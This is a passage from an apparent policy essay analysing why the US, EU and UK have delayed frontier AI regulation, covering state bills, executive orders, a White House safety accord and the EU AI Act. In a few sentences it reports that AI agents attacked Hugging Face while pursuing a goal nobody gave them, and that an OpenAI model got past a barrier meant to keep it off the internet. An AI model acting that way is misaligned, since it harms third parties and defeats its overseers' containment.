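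An inspector at a data center can count chips and read electricity meters today, but cannot easily tell whether the chips are training a model or serving customers. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Yonadav Shavit, 2023) describes a system, still only a proposal, in which chips would save occasional snapshots of a model's weights for inspectors to compare with the training the company has declared.

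Finding every relevant data center is harder. At the speed assumed earlier, a 90-day training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 32,000 H100 chips, which draw roughly 45 megawatts including cooling. A run of 10²⁵ takes about 3,200 chips and 4.5 megawatts, no more than many ordinary data centers use. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that the world was running the equivalent of 16 million H100s at the end of 2025, and that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI together probably had fewer than four million. Inspectors who watched only those companies would miss at least three quarters of the world's AI computing power. backslashN therefore calls Kaplan's figures bad news for international agreements that rely on monitoring large clusters.

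A domestic rule depends less on finding hidden data centers than an international pause does. The companies are few and well known, they keep detailed logs for their own use, and many employees would have to stay silent about a false statement. Verification problems are therefore a much stronger reason to hesitate over an international pause than over a domestic audit requirement.

### Who would do the checking

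Governments have small teams for this work. Britain's AI Security Institute has had a budget of about £66 million a year, and Congress gave CAISI's predecessor $10 million in 2024. The EU's AI Office, which covers far more than frontier safety, had about 125 staff in 2025. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent around $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, roughly 60 times the British institute's annual budget and 500 times the American appropriation. The companies have grown a great deal since then.

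An inspector doesn't need to spend as much as the company it inspects, but a $1 million set of human comparison times would have used up a tenth of that American appropriation. Governments also compete with the companies for staff. One contributor to *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Singer, Bateman and colleagues, has since joined the California office that receives incident reports. Another has joined Anthropic, and an adviser has joined OpenAI.

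A shortage of experts is a good reason to postpone licensing, because understaffed examiners would approve models they didn't understand or delay safe ones. The shortage doesn't justify putting off hiring, though, and legislators who cite it every year without funding more staff are choosing to let it continue.

Rules also need revision, and legislatures are slow. The EU lets the Commission change the compute threshold without a new act. In California, a state department must recommend changes to the definitions each year from 2027, but the legislature has to pass them. Congress would have to delegate a power like the Commission's in clear terms, because American courts stopped deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous laws in 2024. Agencies already use similar powers to update limits on pollutants and lists of controlled drugs.

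### The dispute over evidence

The *International AI Safety Report*, which a panel led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio first published in January 2025, calls the underlying problem an evidence dilemma. Governments may adopt rules that prove useless or harmful if they act early, but may leave society unprepared if they wait for conclusive evidence. Singer and colleagues regard SB 53 as a partial answer because it makes companies produce some of the missing evidence. They also think California needs better evaluators and fuller incident reports.

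*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that requiring a high standard of proof before regulating sounds neutral but favors inaction. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish, and there are no data on harms that haven't happened before. The paper sets out 15 measures to produce evidence, including model registration, incident reports and whistleblower protection.

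In *Advancing science- and evidence-based AI policy*, Bommasani and colleagues (2025) put more weight on evidence as a guide to policy, but they also want policy to generate evidence, for instance through disclosure of safety practices and legal protection for outside researchers who test models in good faith. Neither paper supports waiting for proof before requiring disclosure. The harder disagreement is over how much evidence a government needs before it restricts what companies build.

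METR's work at Anthropic supports Casper and colleagues on one point: evidence of how fast AI is accelerating AI research already exists, and outside experts have seen it, but the public and most legislators haven't. A reporting duty could release that evidence, but more waiting will not.

Other opponents of new rules say existing law is enough. In 2023 four US federal agencies declared that their powers over fraud, discrimination and unfair competition applied to automated systems, and companies can be sued when their products cause injury. This argument is convincing for familiar harms. Regulators don't need a new definition of fraud to deal with a chatbot that gives fraudulent investment advice, and a second set of rules could add costs without adding protection.

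The argument for relying on existing law is weaker for frontier models. The main US law on computer intrusion punishes people who gain access intentionally, and METR's account of the attack on Hugging Face describes agents pursuing a goal that nobody gave them. Hugging Face could sue for negligence, but only because it learned of the attack. Liability also deters a company less when the possible damage exceeds everything the company owns, and it gives the company little reason to disclose a near miss. Existing law therefore leaves gaps inside the company before any harm occurs, which is where testing and reporting duties would apply.

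Some technical difficulties justify waiting. Nobody can yet enforce a numerical limit on existential risk, measure the pace of AI progress on a scale with equal units, or reliably detect a modest training run in a country that wants to hide it. A law that depended on any of these would probably fail. Mandatory testing is feasible now if the law treats the results as warnings and lets an agency replace tests as they become less useful. Incident reports, access for evaluators and whistleblower protection don't depend on capability scores.

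California, New York and Illinois have started with disclosure rules and left limits on capability for later, as one would expect if complexity were delaying regulation. Congress has passed neither kind of rule, so complexity cannot fully explain the federal delay.

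## The United States: stated reasons and the fate of proposed laws

American officials have explained their decisions on AI in veto messages, executive orders, press conferences and social media posts. These statements show which reasons officials chose to give, and later events help show whether those reasons decided the matter. If a governor vetoes a bill, citing one feature, and later signs another bill with the same feature, something else probably mattered more. Timing, votes and changes between drafts provide similar checks.

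### California and New York

In August 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill on AI models that took more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train. It would have required their developers to write a safety plan, keep the ability to shut a model down and hire outside auditors. The state's attorney general could have sued if a violation caused harm. Fifteen months after Altman asked the US Senate for licensing, OpenAI opposed the bill, arguing that it would slow innovation and that such rules should come from the federal government. After obtaining amendments, Anthropic wrote that the bill's benefits likely outweighed its costs. Musk supported it.

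Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting. His main objection was that the bill could give the public a "false sense of security", because it covered only the largest and most expensive models and smaller ones might be just as dangerous. He also objected that it did not take into account whether a model was used in a high-risk setting, and that it might hold back innovation.

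Exactly a year later, Newsom signed SB 53. The new law kept the compute threshold and added a revenue test for its heaviest duties, so it concentrates on the biggest developers at least as much as SB 1047 did. Like SB 1047, it applies regardless of where a model is used. It dropped the shutdown requirement and the compulsory audits. The weight of SB 1047's duties therefore probably decided the veto, rather than the objection in the veto message. Newsom may also have learned from a group of experts he appointed after the veto, which reported in June 2025 in favor of transparency, outside scrutiny and whistleblower protection. Governments that say they need more information before regulating rarely appoint people to gather it, as he did.

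New York followed a similar course. The RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, would have forbidden developers to release models that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, and it set fines of up to $30 million for repeated violations. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December, after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law and cut the maximum fine to $3 million. She presented the amended law as a common standard for the two states while the federal government lagged behind.

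Both governors kept the disclosure duties and removed powers to stop a model. Regulatory complexity would explain this, but so would economic interest, since both states depend on the AI industry and disclosure burdens it little.

### The fight over who may regulate

In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing most AI laws for ten years. Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, took up a version tied to federal broadband money. Supporters of the moratorium argued that fifty different sets of state rules would burden American companies and help China. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it from the bill.

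That vote exaggerates the opposition to the ban. A compromise that would have shortened the ban to five years had just collapsed, and once the measure was certain to lose, its supporters had nothing to gain by voting for it. Even Cruz voted to remove it, and only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it. The vote strongly suggests that the Senate would not block state laws without replacing them, but it gives little reason to think that 99 senators wanted to regulate AI.

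Republican leaders tried later that year to attach preemption to the annual defense bill, and failed again. President Trump then signed an executive order on 11 December 2025. It directed the attorney general to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to list the most burdensome ones. It also threatened to withhold some broadband funds from states with such laws. The stated reason was that American AI companies "must be free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

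An executive order cannot override a state law by itself, because that takes an act of Congress or a court ruling. Hochul signed the RAISE Act about a week after the December order, and SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026. In February the White House told Republican legislators in Utah that it opposed a state bill requiring frontier developers to publish safety plans. The December order had also called for a proposal to Congress, and the White House (2026) produced a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence, which was still only a proposal in July.

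The complaint about fifty sets of rules is reasonable, and companies with offices in several states have made it about many other subjects. It can justify overriding state laws, but it doesn't justify having no federal rules, because a federal version of SB 53 would resolve it completely.

### An executive order canceled and then signed

Trump revoked President Biden's order on AI within hours of returning to office in January 2025. For over a year, that order had required frontier AI developers to tell the federal government about training runs above 10²⁶ operations and to share safety test results. The White House fact sheet *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes Biden's AI policies as "overreaching and harmful".

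The administration changed its approach somewhat because of one model, Claude Mythos, which Anthropic announced in April 2026. The model was unusually good at finding flaws in software, and Anthropic limited it to a small group of trusted organizations. *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that Treasury Secretary Bessent and the chair of the Federal Reserve called an urgent meeting to warn the heads of Wall Street banks. The White House then prepared an order under which companies could let the government examine their most advanced models before release.

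Trump was due to sign the AI executive order on 21 May in front of technology executives, but canceled the event. He told reporters, "We're leading China, we're leading everybody," and said he didn't want to endanger that lead. Nextgov/FCW's *White House postpones signing of AI executive order* (2026), however, reported that the cause was not entirely clear, and that some people familiar with the plans said several chief executives could not attend. PYMNTS, citing Reuters, reported that the delay followed internal discussions and concerns from technology industry figures.

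Twelve days later, on 2 June, Trump signed a similar order without a ceremony. China's position in AI cannot have changed much in that time. O'Brien reports that outsiders could not immediately tell how much the text had changed, but that the review period of up to 30 days was shorter than some in the industry had expected. A shorter review may have been enough to satisfy Trump, in which case the concern about China was real but affected only the details. However, the earlier version was also voluntary, so a company that feared for its lead could have declined to take part. Concern about China is therefore a rather weak explanation for the cancellation.

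The administration firmly rejected compulsion in the White House order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*. The order credits America's lead to a refusal to "stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". The director of the National Security Agency (NSA) decides which models qualify for review, using a classified test of their cyber capabilities. Under one clause, nothing in the section may be read as authorizing mandatory licensing or preclearance of new models. The White House added on social media that oversight of all new models would have "chilling effects on free speech and innovation".

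Senator Mark Warner, a Democrat, welcomed the order but complained that the administration had "belatedly discovered the need to redo something it hastily dismantled". His description is fair but incomplete, since the new process is narrower than Biden's. A concrete danger to banks and government networks led officials to build a testing process within two months, but not to require companies to join it.

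### Bills that never reached a vote

Members of Congress have not lacked proposals. Parekh, summarizing a *New York Times* report, writes that dozens of AI safety bills were on ice by late September 2026. These are the most prominent:

| Sponsors | What the proposal would do |
|---|---|
| Reps. Jay Obernolte (Republican) and Lori Trahan (Democrat) | Make large developers publish safety frameworks that cover catastrophic risk; block state laws on AI development for three years |
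| Sens. John Thune (Republican) and Amy Klobuchar (Democrat), with Cruz | Make frontier companies guard against catastrophic risks under federal oversight |
| Sens. Josh Hawley (Republican) and Richard Blumenthal (Democrat) | Set up an Energy Department program to test advanced AI, including for loss of control |
| Reps. Ted Lieu (Democrat) and Nathaniel Moran (Republican) | Require a "kill switch" in powerful models; let the Department of Homeland Security order shutdowns |
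| Sen. Bernie Sanders (independent) and Rep. Greg Casar (Democrat) | Ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced AI development |

Obernolte and Trahan published a draft on 4 June. It would also have written existing federal AI programs into law, according to Kelley's *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years* (2026). Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reports that the 269-page draft included audits twice a year for OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind, and that House Democrats rejected it within hours. A safety group thought it did too little about the dangers of advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The draft therefore lost support from people who wanted stronger rules, a cause of delay unrelated to China.

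The Senate proposal was stricter than its sponsors' language suggested. Majority Leader Thune publicly recommended a "light touch", but Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, relays a Reuters report that the negotiators' draft would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state laws. A power to block models was among the strongest measures Amodei requested in November, and at least some senior Republicans had been prepared to discuss it two months earlier.

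### What officials answered in September 2026

Amodei's essay appeared on Saturday 12 September. Trump responded the following Monday, calling the warnings about AI a "hoax" and a "sick conspiracy". He wrote that the only guardrail AI needs is a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and added, "We already have tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power over these companies!" Parekh notes that Trump has also said regulation would hurt innovation and give ground to China, and that he told the UN General Assembly later that month that the United States would reject any "globalist" scheme to control the technology.

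Vice President JD Vance was more careful. IANS's *Vance questions AI firms’ push for regulation* (2026) reports that he accepted that AI has risks but felt "a little bit weird" about companies "begging the government to regulate them", which seemed to him "a bit of a Trojan horse". He did not name a company or explain what the push might be hiding. He also said that the United States had to stay ahead of China, and that he would like Congress and the White House to agree on any rules so that they would last.

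Mike Johnson, the Speaker of the House, gave at least five reasons in three days for not regulating AI. He said that fears of AI wiping out humanity were overstated, that guardrails already existed, that the companies could regulate themselves, and that a moratorium would cost America its edge over China. He also told reporters that "Congress is not the expert on this subject". *Thune sees role for Congress on AI* (Kight, Nichols and Santaliz, 2026) adds that Johnson has never used an AI chatbot. An official with this many reasons would probably not change his mind if one were disproved. His point about China also concerned a moratorium, which few of the pending bills would impose. Johnson did allow that "we may need to do something".

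Thune said that guardrails for frontier models "make sense" and spoke of "potential consequential risks", though he also mentioned a race with China and people who always imagine the worst case. Nine days later, he told Kight (2026), in *Thune believes Trump is willing to listen on AI guardrails*, that the threats were real and that Trump was "not really dug in" against guardrails.

Other senators spoke mainly about procedure. In Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026), John Barrasso, the second-ranking Republican, pointed to the short time before the election and to other priorities. Cruz said the question was whether the two parties could agree. Tillis rejected the word "hoax" but wanted the industry to write the first rules, as "a kind of Manhattan Project", with Congress perhaps turning some of them into law. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat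 on Cruz's committee, asked for strong federal standards and independent testing, and opposed overriding state laws with a weak federal standard.

Congress was short of time, but partly by choice. The Senate had just returned from a five-week break, and House leaders gave no sign of staying in session to work on AI. They did schedule a vote on another AI problem, with a bill to protect households from the cost of electricity for data centers. News From The States' *‘Dumbfounds us all’* (2026) called that bill "relatively toothless" and the only action on AI that Congress could plausibly take before the election. Ordinary legislative slowness should affect both subjects equally. The electricity bill may have moved first because voters pay for electricity every month.

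### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, using the president's new name for AI. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Greg Brockman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, sets out its four layers of control:

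1. Internal controls monitor what a model can do and whether it behaves as intended, during both training and deployment. They cover cyber, biological and chemical risks, and should keep models from breaking into other systems.
2. A team inside the company checks that these controls work and that somebody fixes the faults.
3. An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
4. An independent committee of the company's board oversees all this and receives the reports.

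The companies also agreed to meet regularly to set standards. The agreement creates no new legal requirements, though it allows for the measures to eventually become laws or regulations. Trump called the agreement "morally binding". Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei called it only "a start", while Sacks said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety.

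Deutscher (2026), in *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord*, observes that the six firms already followed several of the accord's practices. He also notes that such controls sometimes fail, as when the OpenAI model behind the attack on Hugging Face got past a barrier meant to keep it off the internet. The outside auditor and the board committee could still help at a company that lacks them, but the reports go to the company's own board, and no agency gains the power to act on them.

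The accord also fits badly with Vance's suspicion of the companies. Someone who fears that they would write the rules to suit themselves has reason to draft the rules without them or to ask their smaller rivals for advice, but little reason to let them set their own standards and choose how to meet them. Distrust may explain why officials were unenthusiastic about the plan in Amodei's essay, but not what they did instead.

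The accord did not cause the Senate talks on the legislation to stall. *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate* (Everett and Gold, 2026) reported in the early hours of 29 September, before anyone had signed the accord, that the talks were at a standstill. Cruz and Klobuchar agreed that their committee would not act before the election. Cruz said he was "frustrated" and that any committee session on the bill would have to wait for the weeks between the election and the new Congress. The accord may have relieved the pressure to resume the talks.

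### October to December

Trump had told reporters that he was considering a ten-person safety committee and would soon name an AI "czar". The Washington Examiner reported that on 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force" under Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Together with the NSA's role in the June order, this puts much of the federal work on frontier AI inside the intelligence agencies. In September, Trahan had said that the Commerce Department should be responsible instead, "out in the open where the public can see it".

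By November the president had changed his tone. Early that month, Reuters quoted him as saying "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the country far behind China. On 19 November, according to Bloomberg, he told foreign leaders that AI had "bad elements" that needed careful management, but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

In September, Trump's main public reason for refusing new rules was that the danger was invented. Two months later he accepted that there was some danger and still refused. His policy therefore probably did not depend on disbelief in the risk, although he may never have believed in the larger risks that Amodei describes. He continued to cite China and the burden on industry as reasons.

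The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Sanders and Casar introduced in September, is at the other end of the debate. It would outlaw superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. *Reason*, a libertarian magazine, objected that the definitions would criminalize AI that people already use. The objection from complexity is strongest here, because a ban has to define exactly what it bans. In November Casar called a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, a priority for the next Congress. In early December Sanders described AI as a "national emergency" in a Senate speech and again asked for a pause.

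As of early December, Congress has passed no law that imposes safety duties on frontier developers. Pending bills lapse when the current session ends on 3 January 2027, and sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Parekh reports that the Republican chairman of the House Energy and Commerce Committee had expected a vote no earlier than 2027. He will not schedule that vote, because Democrats won control of both chambers in the November elections (Smith, 2026, *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*). The new majority could bring a federal standard and tougher oversight. It will still need 60 Senate votes for most bills, plus either Trump's signature or a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override a veto.

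### Which reasons recur

| Reason | Who gave it | Evidence on whether it was decisive |
|---|---|---|
| China would catch up | Trump, Vance, Johnson, Thune, Bessent | Survived every change of tone, but officials also cited it against voluntary review |
| Rules would burden innovation | Newsom in 2024, Trump's orders, Thune | Newsom signed once the duties were lighter |
| The companies' motives are suspect | Vance, Sacks | The White House then relied on the companies to police themselves |
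| The danger is exaggerated | Trump, Johnson, Thune in part | Trump softened in November without changing policy |
| Nobody knows what to do | Johnson on expertise, Cruz on the lack of agreement | Several detailed bills already existed |

China is the reason given most often. All the most senior Republicans mentioned it, whether they were open to legislation, like Thune, or against it, like Trump. It is less informative than its frequency suggests, because the same belief about China led Thune to favor light rules and Trump to favor none. Reporters also asked these officials about a slowdown, which naturally prompts an answer about China. Nobody seems to have asked them how requiring companies to report incidents would help China.

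The state laws further weaken the argument about competition with China. All the leading US developers do business in California and already have to comply with SB 53. If Congress copied its duties into federal law, the companies would have to do almost nothing new, so they would lose almost no time to Chinese rivals. State officials may well have worried less about China than a president would, since national security isn't their job, but whatever burden disclosure imposes already exists under state law.

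### Party, growth and the states

Partisan division, with Democrats proposing rules and Republicans blocking them, explains who passed the first state laws better than it explains why the federal bills failed. California, New York and Illinois, the states with frontier laws, all have Democratic governors and legislatures, although it was also a Democratic governor who vetoed the strictest of the early bills. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, called in September for slowing the pace of development. But four of the five proposals in the table of bills have sponsors from both parties. Solender (2026), in *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill*, describes Hawley and Blumenthal together pressing congressional leaders for a vote. Touchberry (2026), in *Congress faces AI test as debate explodes over industry regulation*, finds that Democrats generally want heavier rules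 but that both parties are divided within themselves.

The administration's texts closely fit a growth motive. The June order opens with innovation and investment, and the White House fact sheet highlights a 2025 plan to remove "onerous regulations". Officials also have a lot to lose if technology stocks fall. Smith reports that these stocks lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the midterms, which she sees partly as a response to the new Congress, though markets fall for many reasons at once. The desire for growth and rivalry with China would lead to nearly the same behavior, since a government that wants to lead the world in AI and one that wants to get rich from it will both avoid slowing it down. Rivalry better explains the export controls on chips, but in domestic policy the two motives are almost impossible to separate.

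The conflict between federal and state power explains Congress's inaction better than either of the previous reasons. The 2025 moratorium, the Obernolte–Trahan bill and the Senate draft would all have overridden state laws. Republicans wanted that in return for federal rules, and many Democrats thought the rules too weak to be worth it. Both sides could also tolerate having no deal, since Democrats would keep the laws of California, New York and Illinois, and Republicans would keep a president who would not impose more rules. Each side could therefore sincerely want a federal law and still prefer none to the one on offer. With an election weeks away, each could also hope for better terms afterwards, and the Democrats did gain by waiting.

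Attitudes toward the House bill support this account. Democrats rejected the draft in June, largely over state laws, but in September Jeffries cited Trahan's work on it as an example of what his party was doing about AI. The alarm had made a deal more attractive, but too late for lawmakers to agree on its contents. McDaniel (2026), in *Congress is under pressure to act on AI*, also found that lawmakers were more willing to regulate in September but had no quick way to do it.

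Preemption cannot be the whole explanation, because the Hawley–Blumenthal bill, which is mainly a testing program, also stalled. Such a bill needs leaders who will give it floor time and a president who will sign it. Hawley said the administration was already doing some of this testing informally and that he wanted "a little more process around it". He and the White House disagree about whether that process should be optional.

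### Powers the government already uses

The federal government has begun investigating AI companies. In mid-October the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the consumer protection agency, confirmed to CBS News that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI in an investigation that began in the summer. It reportedly asked for documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic's executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, Axios reported. Anthropic warned that the investigation could be costly and might change how it designs its models.

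The agency needed no new law for this, because it has long had the power to act against unfair or deceptive business practices, and a false public promise can count as deception. The accord could therefore have some legal force if a signatory advertises its outside audits to customers and then doesn't carry them out. However, the FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first violation of the general ban on deception, and it generally acts after something has gone wrong. It also can't use that ban to require testing or reporting from a company that has made no public promises.

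So Trump was partly right that the government already has power over these companies. His administration has used it through subpoenas, classified tests and invitations to the White House. This suggests that officials also delay to keep their discretion, though they rarely say so as openly as Trump did when he named himself as the guardrail. A statute would give the executive branch new powers, but it would also specify when officials must act and when they may not. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned in June that because the NSA director could choose which models to examine, the government could "weaponize" the policy against companies it was fighting, such as Anthropic, which was then in court with the administration over a Pentagon contract.

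A company in that position has a selfish reason to ask for regulation, and the reason has little to do with holding back competitors. Amodei's November proposal would give the government the power to block a model, to protect the public from dangerous ones. It would also protect Anthropic from the government by limiting how officials may use that power.

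## The European Union, the United Kingdom and China compared

If fear of a rival were the only cause of delay, the United States and China would regulate frontier AI least, because each would risk losing ground to the other. Governments with no leading AI company would have less to lose and could act first. The European Union fits this prediction, since it enforces testing and reporting duties that Congress has not passed. Britain does not fit, since it promised a frontier law in 2024 and still has none. China is harder to place because it has made companies register public chatbots since 2023 but has few rules about the dangers that worry Amodei.

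The theory also does not account for dependence on foreign companies. Regulating frontier models does little to slow AI development in a country that builds none, but those companies can refuse to sell to it. British ministers now give this risk as their main reason for not legislating.

### How Europe came to regulate early

The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021 with no separate rules for general-purpose models. After ChatGPT appeared in November 2022, the European Parliament added duties for the models behind such products. In November 2023, with the law almost finished, France, Germany and Italy asked to replace those duties with codes of conduct. Mistral in France and Aleph Alpha in Germany were young companies that hoped to compete with OpenAI. Negotiators kept binding duties in the deal they struck that December, and the Act entered into force on 1 August 2024.

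The episode suggests that a government with an AI company to protect is less willing to regulate, even when no military rival is involved. Italy doesn't fit this explanation well, since it had no comparable company. The Act also benefited from lucky timing, because negotiators agreed on its frontier duties before Trump returned to office and before Chinese models came close to the best American ones.

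Every company that puts a general-purpose model on the EU market must document how it works, inform the firms that build on it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The Act presumes that models above its compute threshold carry "systemic risk". Their developers must also test the models (including by attacking them), assess and reduce large-scale risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents.

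A code of practice from July 2025 describes one way to comply with the Act. It names four dangers that a company must always consider: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, loss of control and harmful manipulation. But each company decides how much risk is acceptable. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused, but the Act binds all of them. The Act also exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, so it is much less certain to apply to models that a company uses only internally.

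### What the EU enforces now

These duties have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for the first year. On 2 August 2026 its AI Office gained the power to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and take a model off the market, according to the Chinese news report *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (Gao, 2026). *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) gives the maximum fine as 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million. The higher figure applies, so a company with a turnover of €50 billion could be fined up to €1.5 billion. Models already on the market in August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

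According to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, the AI Office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. By November the Commission was asking OpenAI and Anthropic for more detail about their safety incidents, including how many there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), published by the Future of Life Institute, also summarizes an open letter urging EU leaders to enforce the Act fully, with evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. The letter complains that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves.

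Checking those declarations takes staff, and the unit that evaluates models has 36, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). Gao reports that Brando Benifei, who helped steer the Act through the European Parliament, complained that the EU learned of the attack on Hugging Face from a company's blog post. The attack came a few weeks before the new powers took effect. Since then, the Commission has at least been able to send companies requests that they risk a fine for answering falsely.

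### What the "digital omnibus" postponed

Headlines about Europe delaying its AI law mostly concern a different part of it. The Act sets rules for "high-risk" systems, such as software that screens job applicants, marks exams or controls a medical device. An amending law, the "digital omnibus" on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and postponed those rules. The law firm Cooley lists the changes in *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*:

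| Part of the AI Act | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems, for example in hiring, education and policing | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside products such as toys and medical devices | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marks on AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Duties for general-purpose models | 2 August 2025 | Unchanged |
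| Enforcement of those duties | 2 August 2026 | Unchanged |

The omnibus tightened the law in places. It banned AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of people without their consent, effective 2 December 2026. It also put the AI Office in charge of most products that a company builds on its own general-purpose model.

Officials said they postponed the high-risk rules because the technical standards were not ready. PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act* gives this as the purpose of the deal that Parliament and the member states reached in May, and Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* gives the same reason. Without the standards, a company that sells recruitment software would have had to prove that it met the law with no agreed way to do so. The explanation is believable because the longest delays fell on the rules that depend most on standards. But it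 doesn't fully justify the delay, because general-purpose models had no finished standards either, and the Commission filled that gap with a code of practice that outside experts wrote in under a year.

The cost to European firms also mattered. In July 2025 the heads of more than 40 companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked for a two-year halt to both the high-risk rules and the duties for general-purpose models. The EU granted most of the delay they wanted for the high-risk rules but none for the general-purpose duties. The omnibus also extended some of the Act's relief for small and medium-sized firms to somewhat larger ones.

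The US government had also pressed Europe. Vance attacked "excessive regulation" of AI at a summit in Paris in February 2025, and that August Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules discriminated against American companies. But the most natural target of US pressure would have been the duties for general-purpose models, which fall mainly on US companies, and the EU kept those on schedule. The postponed rules apply to American software suppliers too, but much of the burden falls on European employers, banks and manufacturers. American pressure therefore probably did not determine what the omnibus postponed, though it may still make the Commission reluctant to fine anyone.

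Slow procedure explains little of the delay. The EU took more than three years to pass the AI Act but just over seven months to amend it, and the amending omnibus took effect six days before the old deadline. A parliament can evidently move quickly when inaction would impose costs on companies at home, but not passing a new frontier law imposes no such costs.

### Britain's missing bill

Labour promised in its 2024 election manifesto to introduce "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". The government made a similar commitment that July in the King's Speech, which sets out its planned laws. It had introduced no such law by October 2026, according to *AI safety*, a House of Commons Library briefing (Rough, 2026).

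The UK government's reasons for delaying AI legislation have changed. In February 2025 the Guardian reported that ministers had put off a bill due before Christmas 2024, partly to align with the new Trump administration. By June 2025 ministers wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright, which meant waiting at least another year.

Pressure for a law grew in September 2026. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) called for a dedicated AI bill and a new regulator. More than 70 MPs and peers asked the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, to back a ban on superintelligence, but the government said a ban was not the right approach (Stan, 2026, *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no*). The AI minister, Kanishka Narayan (2026), wrote to a committee chair that the "full range of potential interventions" remained under consideration.

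Soon afterwards Narayan defended not having a bill by saying that Britain had in effect banned superintelligence already, because it lacked the energy and data centers to build it and because copyright law made it illegal to develop a frontier language model there. He would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". In *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026), the lawyer John Buyers said the minister was overstating the law. A developer that trains on unlicensed material risks a civil lawsuit from the copyright owners, but this is not the same as a ban.

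Copyright may discourage companies from training frontier models in Britain, but they can train them in California and sell them to British hospitals and banks. Getty Images sued Stability AI in Britain over its image generator, but dropped the claim about training because it had no evidence that the training took place there. Narayan's argument would therefore miss most of the problem even if he were right about training.

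Narayan sounded more willing to legislate on 12 October. In his speech *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, he said "We will legislate wherever necessary" and argued that no country could deal with the challenges of AI alone. He told Parliament the same day, in *Artificial Intelligence Policy*, that the government could not rely solely on companies to assess their own risks. The Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) announced that ministers would consider using a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament to protect essential services against loss of control and to get companies to report serious incidents and near misses.

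A week later the government proposed an amendment to that bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that detailed regulations and a consultation with industry would follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a piece on the comment site UnHerd, describes a new clause that would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect and test AI companies anywhere in the world. If that reading is correct, Britain is closer to having a frontier law than its ministers' speeches suggest. But companies would owe new duties only once ministers used these powers. The government also gained powers to regulate AI safety under a policing law this year, mainly to deal with illegal content, and had not used them by October.

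### The fear of losing access

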